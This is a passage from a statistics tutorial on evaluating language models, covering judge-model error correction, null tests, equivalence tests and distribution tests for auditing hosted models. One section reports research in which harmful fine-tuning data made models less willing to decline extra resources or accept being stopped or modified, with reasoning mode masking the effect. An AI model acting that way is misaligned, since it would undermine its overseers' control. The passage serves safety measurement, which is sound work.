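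Programs that extract answers also make mistakes. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, the program found no usable answer in 12.4% of the smallest model's responses on MMLU and 5.4% of the largest model's. A program can also extract an answer to a different question from the one asked. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to rate behaviour in particular societies. GPT-5 occasionally declined and gave a general estimate instead, which a program looking for any number would record as a rating for that society. If a model misreads one of the company's questions, that response also needs its own code rather than a guess at what the model would have recommended.

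The company can resend failed requests, but it should not keep resending refused prompts until the model answers. It should separate requests that returned nothing from responses that reached the token limit, as *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) does. It should then report the number of each kind of unusable response for every model and condition. *GYROval* (2026) reports such counts, but combines refusals and unreadable answers. It also repeats its analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common answer to the same item.

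A stricter check is to calculate bounds. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) counts every truncated response first as wrong, then as correct. If the company counts none of the 30 refusals as cautious, then all of them, the cautious share with the review sentence lies between 55% and 70%, and the effect between 0 and 15 percentage points. These bounds cover only the missing answers, and sampling error adds further uncertainty.

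### How a judge's errors change a difference

Suppose the company also wants to know how often responses contain unsupported factual claims, and uses a judge model to mark those that do. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of responses with such claims that it marks, and its *specificity* is the share of responses without them that it leaves unmarked.

If a share p of responses contain an unsupported claim, the judge correctly marks p × sensitivity of all responses. It also wrongly marks a share (1 − specificity) of the remaining 1 − p. Adding the two gives

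observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both conditions, true rates of 20% and 10% become

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%
0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%.

The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. When the scorer's error rates are the same in both conditions, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's index), which is 0.85 here. Detecting the smaller difference would take about 1.6 times as many independent responses.

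Now suppose the true rate is 10% in both conditions, but the judge's specificity drops to 0.85 with the review sentence, perhaps because the model's wording becomes more formal. The observed rate is still 13.5% under the baseline, but it rises to 22.5% with the review sentence (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15). The judge's errors created this 9-point difference, and collecting more responses would only make it look more certain.

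### Judges whose errors depend on what they score

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested for this problem with 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Six models answered under six conditions, some of which pressed them to accept that the invented thing was real. An automatic scorer, which combined written rules with a judge model for ambiguous cases, marked responses that made unsupported claims. Crayton compared the scorer's labels with those of another model, Mistral Large 3, which did not see the scorer's labels.

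In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the two sets of labels agreed 92% of the time. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.916. But the scorer mislabelled 1 of 38 acceptable responses (2.6%) in one condition and 7 of 21 (33.3%) in another. These samples are small, and a test across all six conditions did not rule out equal error rates (p = 0.11).

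The better evidence comes from Crayton's comparison of 300 model-question pairs under four follow-up prompts. According to the automatic scorer, a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral one. With Mistral's labels, the difference was 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8). The scorer therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points relative to Mistral (1.3 to 12.8). Switching to Mistral's labels reduced a second effect from 11.3 to 7.0 points, still clearly above zero, and hardly changed a third. The scorer was adequate for those two comparisons but misleading for the first.

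No human labelled these responses. Labels from a third model, MiniMax M3, differed from Mistral's in only 4.75% of the 1,200 cases and also gave a first effect of 2.3 points, but the two models may make the same mistakes.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) checked the verdicts of three judge models against software tests, using code that 35 agents had written for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, accepted between 2% and 69% of the code that failed the tests, depending on the agent. On the same tasks, all three judges accepted failed code more often when it came from more capable agents. When one agent was updated, its success rate fell by 0.4 points according to the tests but rose by 9.6 points according to GPT-6 Sol. The tests are also imperfect, but they don't depend on a judge's impression of the code.

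### Hiding the condition and checking the labels

The company should shuffle the responses from all conditions and give the judge only the question and the response, without the system prompt or the condition's name. Irrelevant labels influenced several of the judges in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, so a condition's name could influence a judge too. Even relevant information can change a judge's errors. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looking for errors wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question as well as the answer, and 20% when it saw the answer alone. The proposed explanation is that the judge came to its own answer after seeing the question and marked the response against it.

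A response can also reveal its condition, for example by ending with "since this will be reviewed". The company should remove such phrases by a fixed rule applied to every condition, and keep the original responses. If removing the phrases changes the labels, the company should report both results, because the phrases may be part of the behaviour it wants to measure.

A judge's errors can differ between conditions even when the condition is hidden. The judges in Li's study saw only the task and the code, not the agent's name, and their errors still depended on the agent. People therefore need to label a random sample from every condition, without knowing the condition or the judge's verdict. A sample of difficult cases helps to find mistakes but gives a wrong estimate of how common they are. Crayton's scorer had an F1 score of only 0.669 on such a sample.

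The hand-labelled samples may have to be large. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false-positive rates, when those rates are around 20 to 30%, takes about 292 acceptable responses per condition, which is more than the company's 200 responses per set. People also disagree about labels. In one of the data sets Li used, two experts gave the same verdict on 89% of the web-agent runs they both assessed.

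Scoring everything again with a judge from another model family guards against a judge that is biased towards its own family. The evidence for this bias is mixed. In the same web-agent data, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. All 15 evaluators, from several families, accepted Claude's failures more often than other agents' failures. Changing the judge would not have revealed that error, so agreement between judges can't replace hand labels.

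### Correcting the rates

If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the earlier equation for p:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening. It turns 22.5% back into (0.225 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75, or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from hand-labelled responses and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. In the paper's simulations, intervals from uncorrected judge scores almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals can be wide. They spanned 18 to 27 percentage points for the share of comparisons a model wins on Chatbot Arena.

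Each condition needs its own correction. If the company measured specificity only under the baseline and used 0.95 for both conditions, it would correct 22.5% to 20.6%, and the false difference would grow from 9 points to 10.6. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a far larger error on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of Mistral Large put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. Li found that reusing the old version's error rates for a new version raised the comparison's average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

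Separate corrections avoid this bias but add noise. Suppose the company has 200 judged responses and another 100 hand-labelled ones in each condition, all independent, with the error rates above. Correction would raise the standard error of the difference from 3.8 to 7.3 points. Using only the hand labels would give a standard error of 4.2 points, so the company would do better to ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, although a judge improved on human labels alone in an easier test.

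*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the judge's average over all responses in each condition and adds the average difference (hand label minus judge label) in the hand-labelled sample. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the hand labels poorly. In Fiedler's biology case, it was the only method that got the direction right, though it overstated the gap. Lee and colleagues show that PPI can be biased if the true rate in the hand-labelled sample differs from that in the full set. The company should therefore draw the sample at random within each condition.

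The same approach works for graded ratings, where a judge that avoids the ends of the scale makes differences smaller. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that the PPI-based corrections kept the false-positive rate close to its intended level in tests on real judge data.

To test whether a rate is below a limit, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the corresponding rate the judge would be expected to report, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a limit of 10% becomes an observed rate of 13.5%. If the sensitivity and specificity are estimated from 100 hand-labelled responses, 10 of which contain an unsupported claim, and the judge then scores 10,000 others, it must mark fewer than about 9.7% as containing such a claim for the model to pass at the 5% level. If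 the error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be about 12.9%.

Each model produces only 400 responses in the company's main comparison, so people can label all of them. The company can keep the judge for the secondary comparisons.

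## Checking the experiment with null tests and known effects

An experiment with careful scoring can still have faults elsewhere, such as a server that runs one condition differently or a mistake in the analysis code. Researchers look for these faults by running the whole experiment on cases where they already know the answer, which is called calibration. A null test, where there is no real effect to find, should show a difference close to zero. A positive control, where the researchers introduce an effect they know to be real, should show that effect. Repeating the control at known strengths, from weak to strong, shows how small an effect the experiment can detect.

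### Null tests

Model A gave 110 cautious answers under the baseline and 112 when the company repeated it, a difference of 1 percentage point. Under the variances assumed earlier, the standard error of this comparison is √[(0.16/5 + 0.16/5)/40], or 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But a fault would have to shift the result by about 11 points for this null test to detect it 80% of the time. Averaging the null tests of all three models lowers the required shift to about 6.5 points.

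A study with many arms can also count false alarms. Kaplan, in the fine-tuning study mentioned earlier, sampled every arm twice. On questions about self-interest, the differences between the two samples averaged 0.6 percentage points across 40 arms, though the difference in any one arm was typically about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 arms, the number expected if the intervals are correct.

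Even 40 null tests are a coarse check. Five or more exclusions of zero would have been suspicious, because that happens less than 5% of the time when the intervals are correct. But if Kaplan's intervals had been too narrow and excluded zero in 10% of null tests, there would still have been fewer than five exclusions about 63% of the time.

Researchers can run thousands of null tests on existing data by shuffling it. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes a search for the kinds of question on which a model makes unusually many errors. The researchers shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times. Any pattern in the shuffled data was therefore a coincidence, but on one benchmark the search still confirmed at least one pattern in 3.7 to 8.4% of the shuffles, depending on its settings. Shuffling tests the analysis, but not how the researchers collected the responses.

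A model's total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many of its individual answers change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems in one run and 8 in a retest, but it gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. Claims about individual questions therefore need a null test that compares answers question by question.

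### What a null test can miss

A null test reveals only faults that affect its two samples differently. Both samples come from the same arm, so they would agree even if the scorer made more mistakes on one arm's style of writing than on another's. Kaplan argues that a scorer's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, but the null tests are not the direct evidence of this that Kaplan takes them to be. A null test would not have caught the false difference in Crayton's study, where the scorer's errors varied between conditions.

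Fixing the random seed can also make a null test pass by hiding variation between runs. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that runs of an agent benchmark with the same seed were identical, but using a different seed changed up to 17% of an agent's outcomes.

The two samples should therefore differ in every incidental way that the real conditions do. Kaplan reran the unmodified model in every session and found that its results varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which are separate launches of the same software. Two samples from one server would not have shown this. The largest difference Kaplan reports is 2.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.6), with the model giving acceptable answers less often on a later server than on the first. The gap shrank to 0.3 points when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position,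 so part of it may have come from the scoring.

If the conditions are separately trained models, the null test has to repeat the training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes. They then trained one recipe three times, changing only the random seed. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range wider than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Drawing more answers from a single trained model would not have revealed this variation. They calculated that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per recipe.

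The best null test also runs the software that the real change uses. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) compared several ways of making models cheaper to run. One was speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the full model accepts or rejects each one. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as the full model's output, apart from rounding.

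Comparing two ordinary samples from the full model tested the judge and the analysis. Comparing speculative decoding with those samples also tested the text-generation software and exposed two defects during development. On 220 prompts and a seven-point quality scale, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 gave differences of −0.05 and +0.05 points on these two null tests, and both intervals included zero.

For Llama 3.1, the speculative-decoding test gave a difference of −0.14 points (95% interval −0.27 to −0.01). This interval excludes zero, but with four null tests across the two models, at least one would do so by chance about 19% of the time. However, the deficit came mostly from difficult multi-step problems, where the responses were also about a third longer than normal, and a looser version of speculative decoding had a similar deficit. A software fault is therefore plausible, though Kaplan could not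 identify one.

The company can apply the same idea by running the code that inserts the review sentence with an empty sentence.

### Positive controls and known doses

An experiment that can never detect anything will pass its null tests. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, asked two judge models to compare answers to 102 tasks under neutral and strict instructions. When the two answers were identical, neither judge ever preferred one of them under either set of instructions. When one answer was better, the judges chose it 82% and 87% of the time under neutral instructions, but only 59% and 79% under strict ones. The null test did not reveal this drop.

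A positive control should be about as hard to detect as the effect under study. Yang and colleagues' control, a question about the patient's gender, was far easier to detect.

The researchers also have to predict the control's effect correctly. In *Calibrating the Instrument*, a message meant to raise simulated citizens' trust in an institution slightly lowered it instead. At two of three temperatures, even the strongly positive message lowered trust among those who had little to begin with.

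In the September paper, Kaplan checked the experiment with two versions of "early exit", a shortcut that skips the model's later layers. Earlier measurements had shown losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points, which Kaplan recorded as predictions before the run. The new losses were 1.07 and 1.67 points. They matched the predicted direction and order but were much larger, which Kaplan attributes to a different sampling method and the addition of harder problems. An effect measured in one setting therefore can't be used as an exact standard in another.

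A planted effect avoids this uncertainty because the researchers set its size themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports no unusual curvature in how a model's behaviour responds to changes in its parameters. To show that their estimator could have detected such curvature, the researchers planted a case with a true value of 4 and required an estimate above 3, and the estimator returned 4.00.

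The company can plant effects of known size in its own data. Suppose that adding "When in doubt, choose the safer option" raises model A's share of cautious answers from 55% to 85%. If the company replaces a random fifth of the baseline responses with responses from this condition, it creates a true effect of 0.2 × 30, or 6 percentage points. Comparing many such mixtures with the repeated baseline shows how often the analysis detects an effect of that size, and the company can vary the fraction to test other sizes. The mixtures don't show how the model would react to a weaker instruction. Testing that would require new responses.

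Planted effects can reveal that a study is too small. *Measurement Under Selection* simulated a single real pattern, and the search rarely confirmed it when the error rates differed by only 5 to 15 percentage points. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio, had a clean null result and working positive controls, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

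### Testing for equivalence

A nonsignificant result does not show that two conditions are the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) committed in advance not to interpret it that way, because a small enough evaluation never detects anything. To claim equivalence within a margin m, stated beforehand, researchers try to reject two possibilities, that the true difference is −m or lower and that it is m or higher. If d is the estimate and SE its standard error, they can reject both at the 5% level when

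(d + m)/SE > 1.645 and (m − d)/SE > 1.645.

This procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% at one end.

Suppose the company finds that the review sentence raises model B's share of cautious answers from 70% to 74%. With 40 questions and five samples, the standard error is 4.3 points and the p-value is 0.35. The company can't conclude from this that the sentence has no effect on model B, because the 90% interval runs from −3 to 11 points and the true effect could be larger than the 7 points estimated for model A. With a margin of 5 points, the company can rule out a decrease that large, since (4 + 5)/4.3 is 2.1, but not an increase, since (5 − 4)/4.3 is 0.2.

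The planned experiment could not show equivalence within 5 points whatever the estimate, because its 90% interval is 14 points wide and the range from −5 to 5 is only 10. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires a margin of about 2.9 standard errors. A 5-point margin therefore requires a standard error of 1.7 points, which would take about 250 questions with five samples each, or 90 questions with 20 samples each.

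The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin, the largest difference that still counts as equivalent. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five versions of a model in pairs. Five of the 10 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02 on the model's prediction error, and all 10 were with a margin of 0.03. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can often get the answer they want.

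Published margins have different justifications. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is only about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare eight similar models, because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. The second reason is weaker, since a difference can matter to users even when it is much smaller than the gap to another group.

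Two conditions can also be equivalent within a chosen margin and still differ statistically significantly. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of 10 points. Twelve models scored equivalently in the two languages, although four of them had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

Kaplan's September paper set its margin at 0.3 points before the run. Storing Qwen2.5's weights with 4 bits each instead of 16 changed the quality score by 0.01 points (95% interval −0.10 to 0.12), well within the margin. For Chinese text alone, the estimated change was −0.16 points (interval −0.42 to 0.10). The paper's summary describes the 4-bit model as indistinguishable from the original in Chinese too, but the interval includes losses of more than 0.3 points. At 3 bits, the overall loss was 0.70 points for Qwen2.5 and 1.84 for Llama 3.1, far outside the margin.

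### Kaplan's series of harmful doses

In the October study, Kaplan used these checks to test whether harmful training data changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. One set of 30 questions tested whether a model declines resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs. Another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question had six paraphrases, giving 180 prompts per set, and Kaplan resampled whole questions to calculate the intervals. A third set contained 35 harmful requests without paraphrases.

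Kaplan tested two open models, Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Only Qwen3.5 can reason before answering. Each fine-tune used 6,000 medical questions. The dose was the percentage of correct answers that Kaplan replaced with subtly harmful ones, and it ranged from 0% to 100%.

The 0% fine-tune was the reference because even training on correct advice changed the models. After that training, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's with reasoning off fell by 31 points. With the unmodified models as the reference, these drops would have looked like effects of the harmful advice. With reasoning off, Qwen's 25% fine-tune gave acceptable answers on self-interest 4.7 points less often than the 0% fine-tune, but about as often as the unmodified model, so a comparison with the unmodified model would not have shown this difference.

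The smallest difference that Kaplan could detect 80% of the time depended on the model and the questions:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% against 0% | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% against 0% | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | 21.7 points |
| Llama, 0% against unmodified | 10.8 points | 11.3 points | 19.6 points |

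Self-interest was easiest to measure in Qwen with reasoning on, because about 95% of its answers were acceptable and they varied little. Detecting a 5-point difference in the other two cases would take 50 to 140 questions. The scorer caused only 2 to 16% of the variability on self-interest, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better scorer, although a better scorer might still reduce bias.

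The main results are the changes in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, relative to the 0% fine-tune:

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At the 75% dose, Qwen's change with reasoning on was too small to detect. With reasoning off, the same weights gave acceptable answers 30.4 percentage points less often. A separate test on new medical questions showed that the model had learned the harmful behaviour. At the same dose, it gave harmful medical advice 42% of the time with reasoning off and 2% with it on.

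Kaplan also measured the model's activations along a direction associated with seeking power. When a quarter of the fine-tuning data was harmful, this measurement had moved 20% of the way from its value at 0% harmful data to its value at 100%. It had moved 49% of the way at half and 71% at three quarters. The measurement is sensitive to harmful data but not specific to it, since training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

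### How firm the results are

For the 75% fine-tune with reasoning on, the 90% interval for the change in self-interest runs from −2.9 to 0.9 points. The whole interval is within 5 points of zero. Kaplan had that threshold in mind when planning the experiments but did not set it as a formal margin before measuring. The interval does not include variation between servers, and the two fine-tunes ran on different servers. Allowing another 3 points for that variation would extend the interval beyond −5.

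Qwen sometimes used up all its tokens on reasoning before it answered. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. In a later experiment, Kaplan stopped the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer. The 75% fine-tune then showed a detectable drop of about 4 points. The main experiment may therefore have missed a small effect with reasoning on.

The 30.4-point drop with reasoning off is also uncertain. Two later experiments measured the same two fine-tunes without reasoning and found drops of 21 and 23 points. All three drops are much larger than anything found at this dose with reasoning on, so the contrast is convincing.

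Other null results in the study are much less informative. The 25% fine-tune with reasoning off had no significant effect on self-interest, but its 90% interval includes a drop of 9.2 points. For Llama, training on correct medical advice could have lowered the share by up to 8.6 points, and training on prudent financial advice by up to 6.4.

A measure can stay nearly constant while other behaviour changes. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the unmodified Qwen, as if it had written them. The model's self-interest score changed by less than a point, with a 90% interval well within 5 points. But it failed to finish its answer to 55 of 790 prompts, compared with none when the exchanges were correct.

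Kaplan ran most doses only once, including the 0% fine-tune that is the baseline for all the others. Repeating the full dose with a new seed gave nearly the same result for Qwen, but for Llama the drop was 25.3 points instead of 30.6. The study is a preprint by a single author, and it covers two small models that Kaplan deliberately trained on harmful data. It does not show how often ordinary updates cause such changes, or whether reasoning would hide them in larger models.

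### What a fixed setting can hide

If Kaplan had tested Qwen only with reasoning on, the 75% fine-tune would have looked safe, even though the null tests came out as they should and the experiment detected the effect of the full dose. These checks show that an experiment works at the settings it uses, but results obtained with a setting held constant apply only to that setting.

A ceiling effect explains only part of the contrast. With reasoning on, the 0% fine-tune already gave acceptable answers 96.6% of the time, which left fewer borderline answers to change. But the difference remains on the log-odds scale, where the 75% dose lowered the score by about 0.3 with reasoning on and 1.7 with it off. Letting the model write just 256 tokens of reasoning before answering reduced the drop from 21 points to 5.

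The choice of system prompt can hide an effect in the same way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless conversations and code with security flaws. They asked the models questions unrelated to code and counted misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice. Without a system prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code and 25.0% when 90% was.

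It is hard to predict whether a setting will improve or worsen a model's behaviour. In *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), the largest Qwen3 model tested gave misaligned responses to 23.1% of the prompts in one safety test with reasoning on, and to 7.6% with it off. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in 11 models and measured what it calls warm restraint. With reasoning on, three models scored significantly better and none significantly worse.

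The company should therefore list the settings its customers can change and repeat the main comparison at the most important ones. If it repeats the planned experiment with reasoning off, it can reliably detect a difference of about 17 points between the two effects. That would be enough to detect a difference as large as Kaplan's, but a smaller one could easily go undetected.

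## Testing whether two sets of responses share a distribution

The company's main measure, the share of cautious answers, misses any change that leaves that share the same. To look for changes of every kind, the company can test whether responses to the same questions come from the same distribution under both conditions. The hypothesis is P = Q, where P and Q are the distributions of responses under the two conditions. There are too many possible responses to estimate the probability of each, but the company can instead test whether responses from different conditions resemble each other less than responses from the same condition do.

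### The maximum mean discrepancy by hand

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) makes this comparison with a *kernel*, a function k that gives the similarity of two responses. If y and y′ are independent responses from P, and z and z′ are independent responses from Q, then

MMD = average k(y, y′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 × average k(y, z).

If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. Suppose model A answers a question about spare money three times under each condition, always in three words:

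| Baseline | Review sentence |
|---|---|
| invest it now | repay it now |
| invest it all | repay it soon |
| invest half now | repay half now |

Let the kernel be the number of positions at which two answers have the same word. The company can then calculate the MMD in four steps:

1. Within the baseline, the three pairs of answers match at 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67.
2. Within the review condition, the pairs also match at 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67.
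3. Between the conditions there are nine pairs, with nine matches in total, an average of 1.
4. The statistic is 1.67 + 1.67 − 2 × 1 = 1.33.

The first two steps leave out comparisons of an answer with itself, because these would be perfect matches and make the two sets look more different than they are.

With many questions, the kernel compares only answers to the same question, and the overall MMD is the average of the MMDs for the individual questions. Opposite changes in answers about money and health therefore don't cancel out.

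### Shuffling the labels

To judge whether 1.33 is large, the company can use a permutation test. If the review sentence has no effect, the labels "baseline" and "review" are arbitrary, and all ten ways of dividing the six answers into two groups of three were equally likely. The real division gives 1.33, the next two give 0.78, and the other seven range from 0.22 down to −0.89. One division in ten gives a statistic of at least 1.33, so the p-value is 0.1.

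Six answers can't give a smaller p-value. With five answers per condition there are 126 divisions, and the p-value for a single question can fall to 0.008. Over 40 questions there are far too many divisions to list, so the company would shuffle the labels at random, perhaps 10,000 times, and calculate

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

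The company should shuffle the labels separately within each question, because its design gives every question exactly five baseline answers and five with the review sentence. Shuffling all 400 answers together would leave about three quarters of the questions with unequal numbers, such as seven and three. This imbalance would add variation to the shuffled statistics that can't affect the real one, which would usually make a true difference harder to detect. Gao and colleagues shuffle the whole pool in their permutation test, but they also treat the prompts as random draws, so the number of answers per prompt can vary in their real data too.

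Some designs require keeping all the answers to a question together when shuffling. If each question appeared under only one condition, its five answers would share whatever is peculiar to that question, and shuffling them individually would wrongly treat them as five independent pieces of evidence. The same problem arises if the five answers come from one conversation and influence each other.

When every question appears under both conditions, moving a question's answers together means swapping its two condition labels. This doesn't work with the MMD described above, because the formula treats the two sets alike, so a swap leaves each question's MMD unchanged. The company would need a signed measure, such as the difference in the share of cautious answers, or a kernel that also compares answers to different questions.

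### What the kernel counts as a difference

The kernel determines which changes the test can detect. The table shows the statistic for the six answers with four kernels. The task score counts every "repay" answer as cautious. The values are on different scales, so only the zero can be interpreted directly.

| Kernel | Similarity of two answers | Statistic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 | 0 | Long answers are rarely identical |
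| Hamming | Number of positions that match | 1.33 | One extra word or character shifts everything after it |
| All substrings | Number of shared sequences of any length | 1.56 | Slow to compute |
| Task score | 1 if both are cautious, otherwise 0 | 1 | Misses every other change |
| Embedding | Closeness of the two texts' embeddings | Depends on the embedding model | Can miss small changes of wording that reverse the meaning |

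With enough data, the exact-match and all-substrings kernels detect any difference between P and Q. Gao and colleagues point out that a small sample may contain no duplicates, in which case the exact-match statistic is zero regardless of how P and Q differ.

The Hamming kernel cannot detect changes in how words combine if each word's probability in each position stays the same. Its MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the two conditions' probabilities for every word in every position. Suppose a model answers "repay loans" or "invest savings" equally often under the baseline, and "repay savings" or "invest loans" equally often after an edit. Each word is as common in each position as before, so the Hamming MMD is zero, although every answer has changed.

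The kernel is also sensitive to formatting. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service with a copy they ran themselves. The Hamming test found a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. When they restored the space, the test found a difference in 21% of trials.

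A kernel that allows for such shifts can still perform worse. Gao and colleagues also tried one based on edit distance, the count of changes that Yang and colleagues used to match the sizes of their edits. It detected a 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 only 15% of the time, while the Hamming kernel detected it 93% of the time. One likely reason is that their formula makes similarity fall exponentially with each edit, so two long texts that differ in many places score almost zero, much as they do with exact match.

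### The first audit of hosted language models

Gao and colleagues introduced this approach to check whether a company that hosts an open model serves the model it advertises. In their simulations, a model continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. The changes to detect were a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text) and three kinds of quantization (storing the model's weights with fewer bits). With an average of ten samples per prompt in each set, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level.

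The median hides large differences between models:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test also rejected P = Q in 4 to 7% of comparisons between a model and itself, so the 8% and 6% in the last column are no better than chance. It was also weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. With enough samples, the other tests could detect that change reliably, while the power of the Hamming test rose only slowly. The difference apparently lies largely in features of the text that the Hamming kernel doesn't capture.

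The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues replaced one model with another and compared the text character by character, the test's power was 100% for every pair outside the Llama family. Power was lower for some pairs within the family, at 75% for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and 76% for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and 3.1.

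The commercial audit found that 11 of 31 hosted versions differed from Meta's weights. A version failed only if it differed from the weights at both 32 and 16 bits. Under this rule, a provider doesn't fail just for using 16-bit weights, but other changes are harder to detect. Perplexity's versions failed every test. On the Wikipedia task, its version of Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's versions all passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, and according to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

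A failed test doesn't show that a provider has made a model worse. Gao and colleagues compared characters, so a formatting fault like the missing space could explain some of the 11 failures. Such a fault probably doesn't fully explain the result for Perplexity, whose sample responses also appear less varied than those from Meta's weights.

They also compared the MMD with accuracy on programming problems. Pairs of providers with a larger MMD tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relation was moderate (R² = 0.39). In some pairs, both versions solved fewer than 10% of the problems, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense, so the MMD was large even though their accuracy was similar.

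### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Gao and colleagues' test costs less than a dollar, but running it every hour for a year would be expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, the researchers average each token's log probability over several requests. They compare two sets of responses by taking the average absolute difference between the sets' token averages, and obtain a p-value by shuffling the labels that mark which set each response belongs to.

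The method was tested on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models. Success was measured by the AUC, the probability that the statistic is larger for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | $0.14 |
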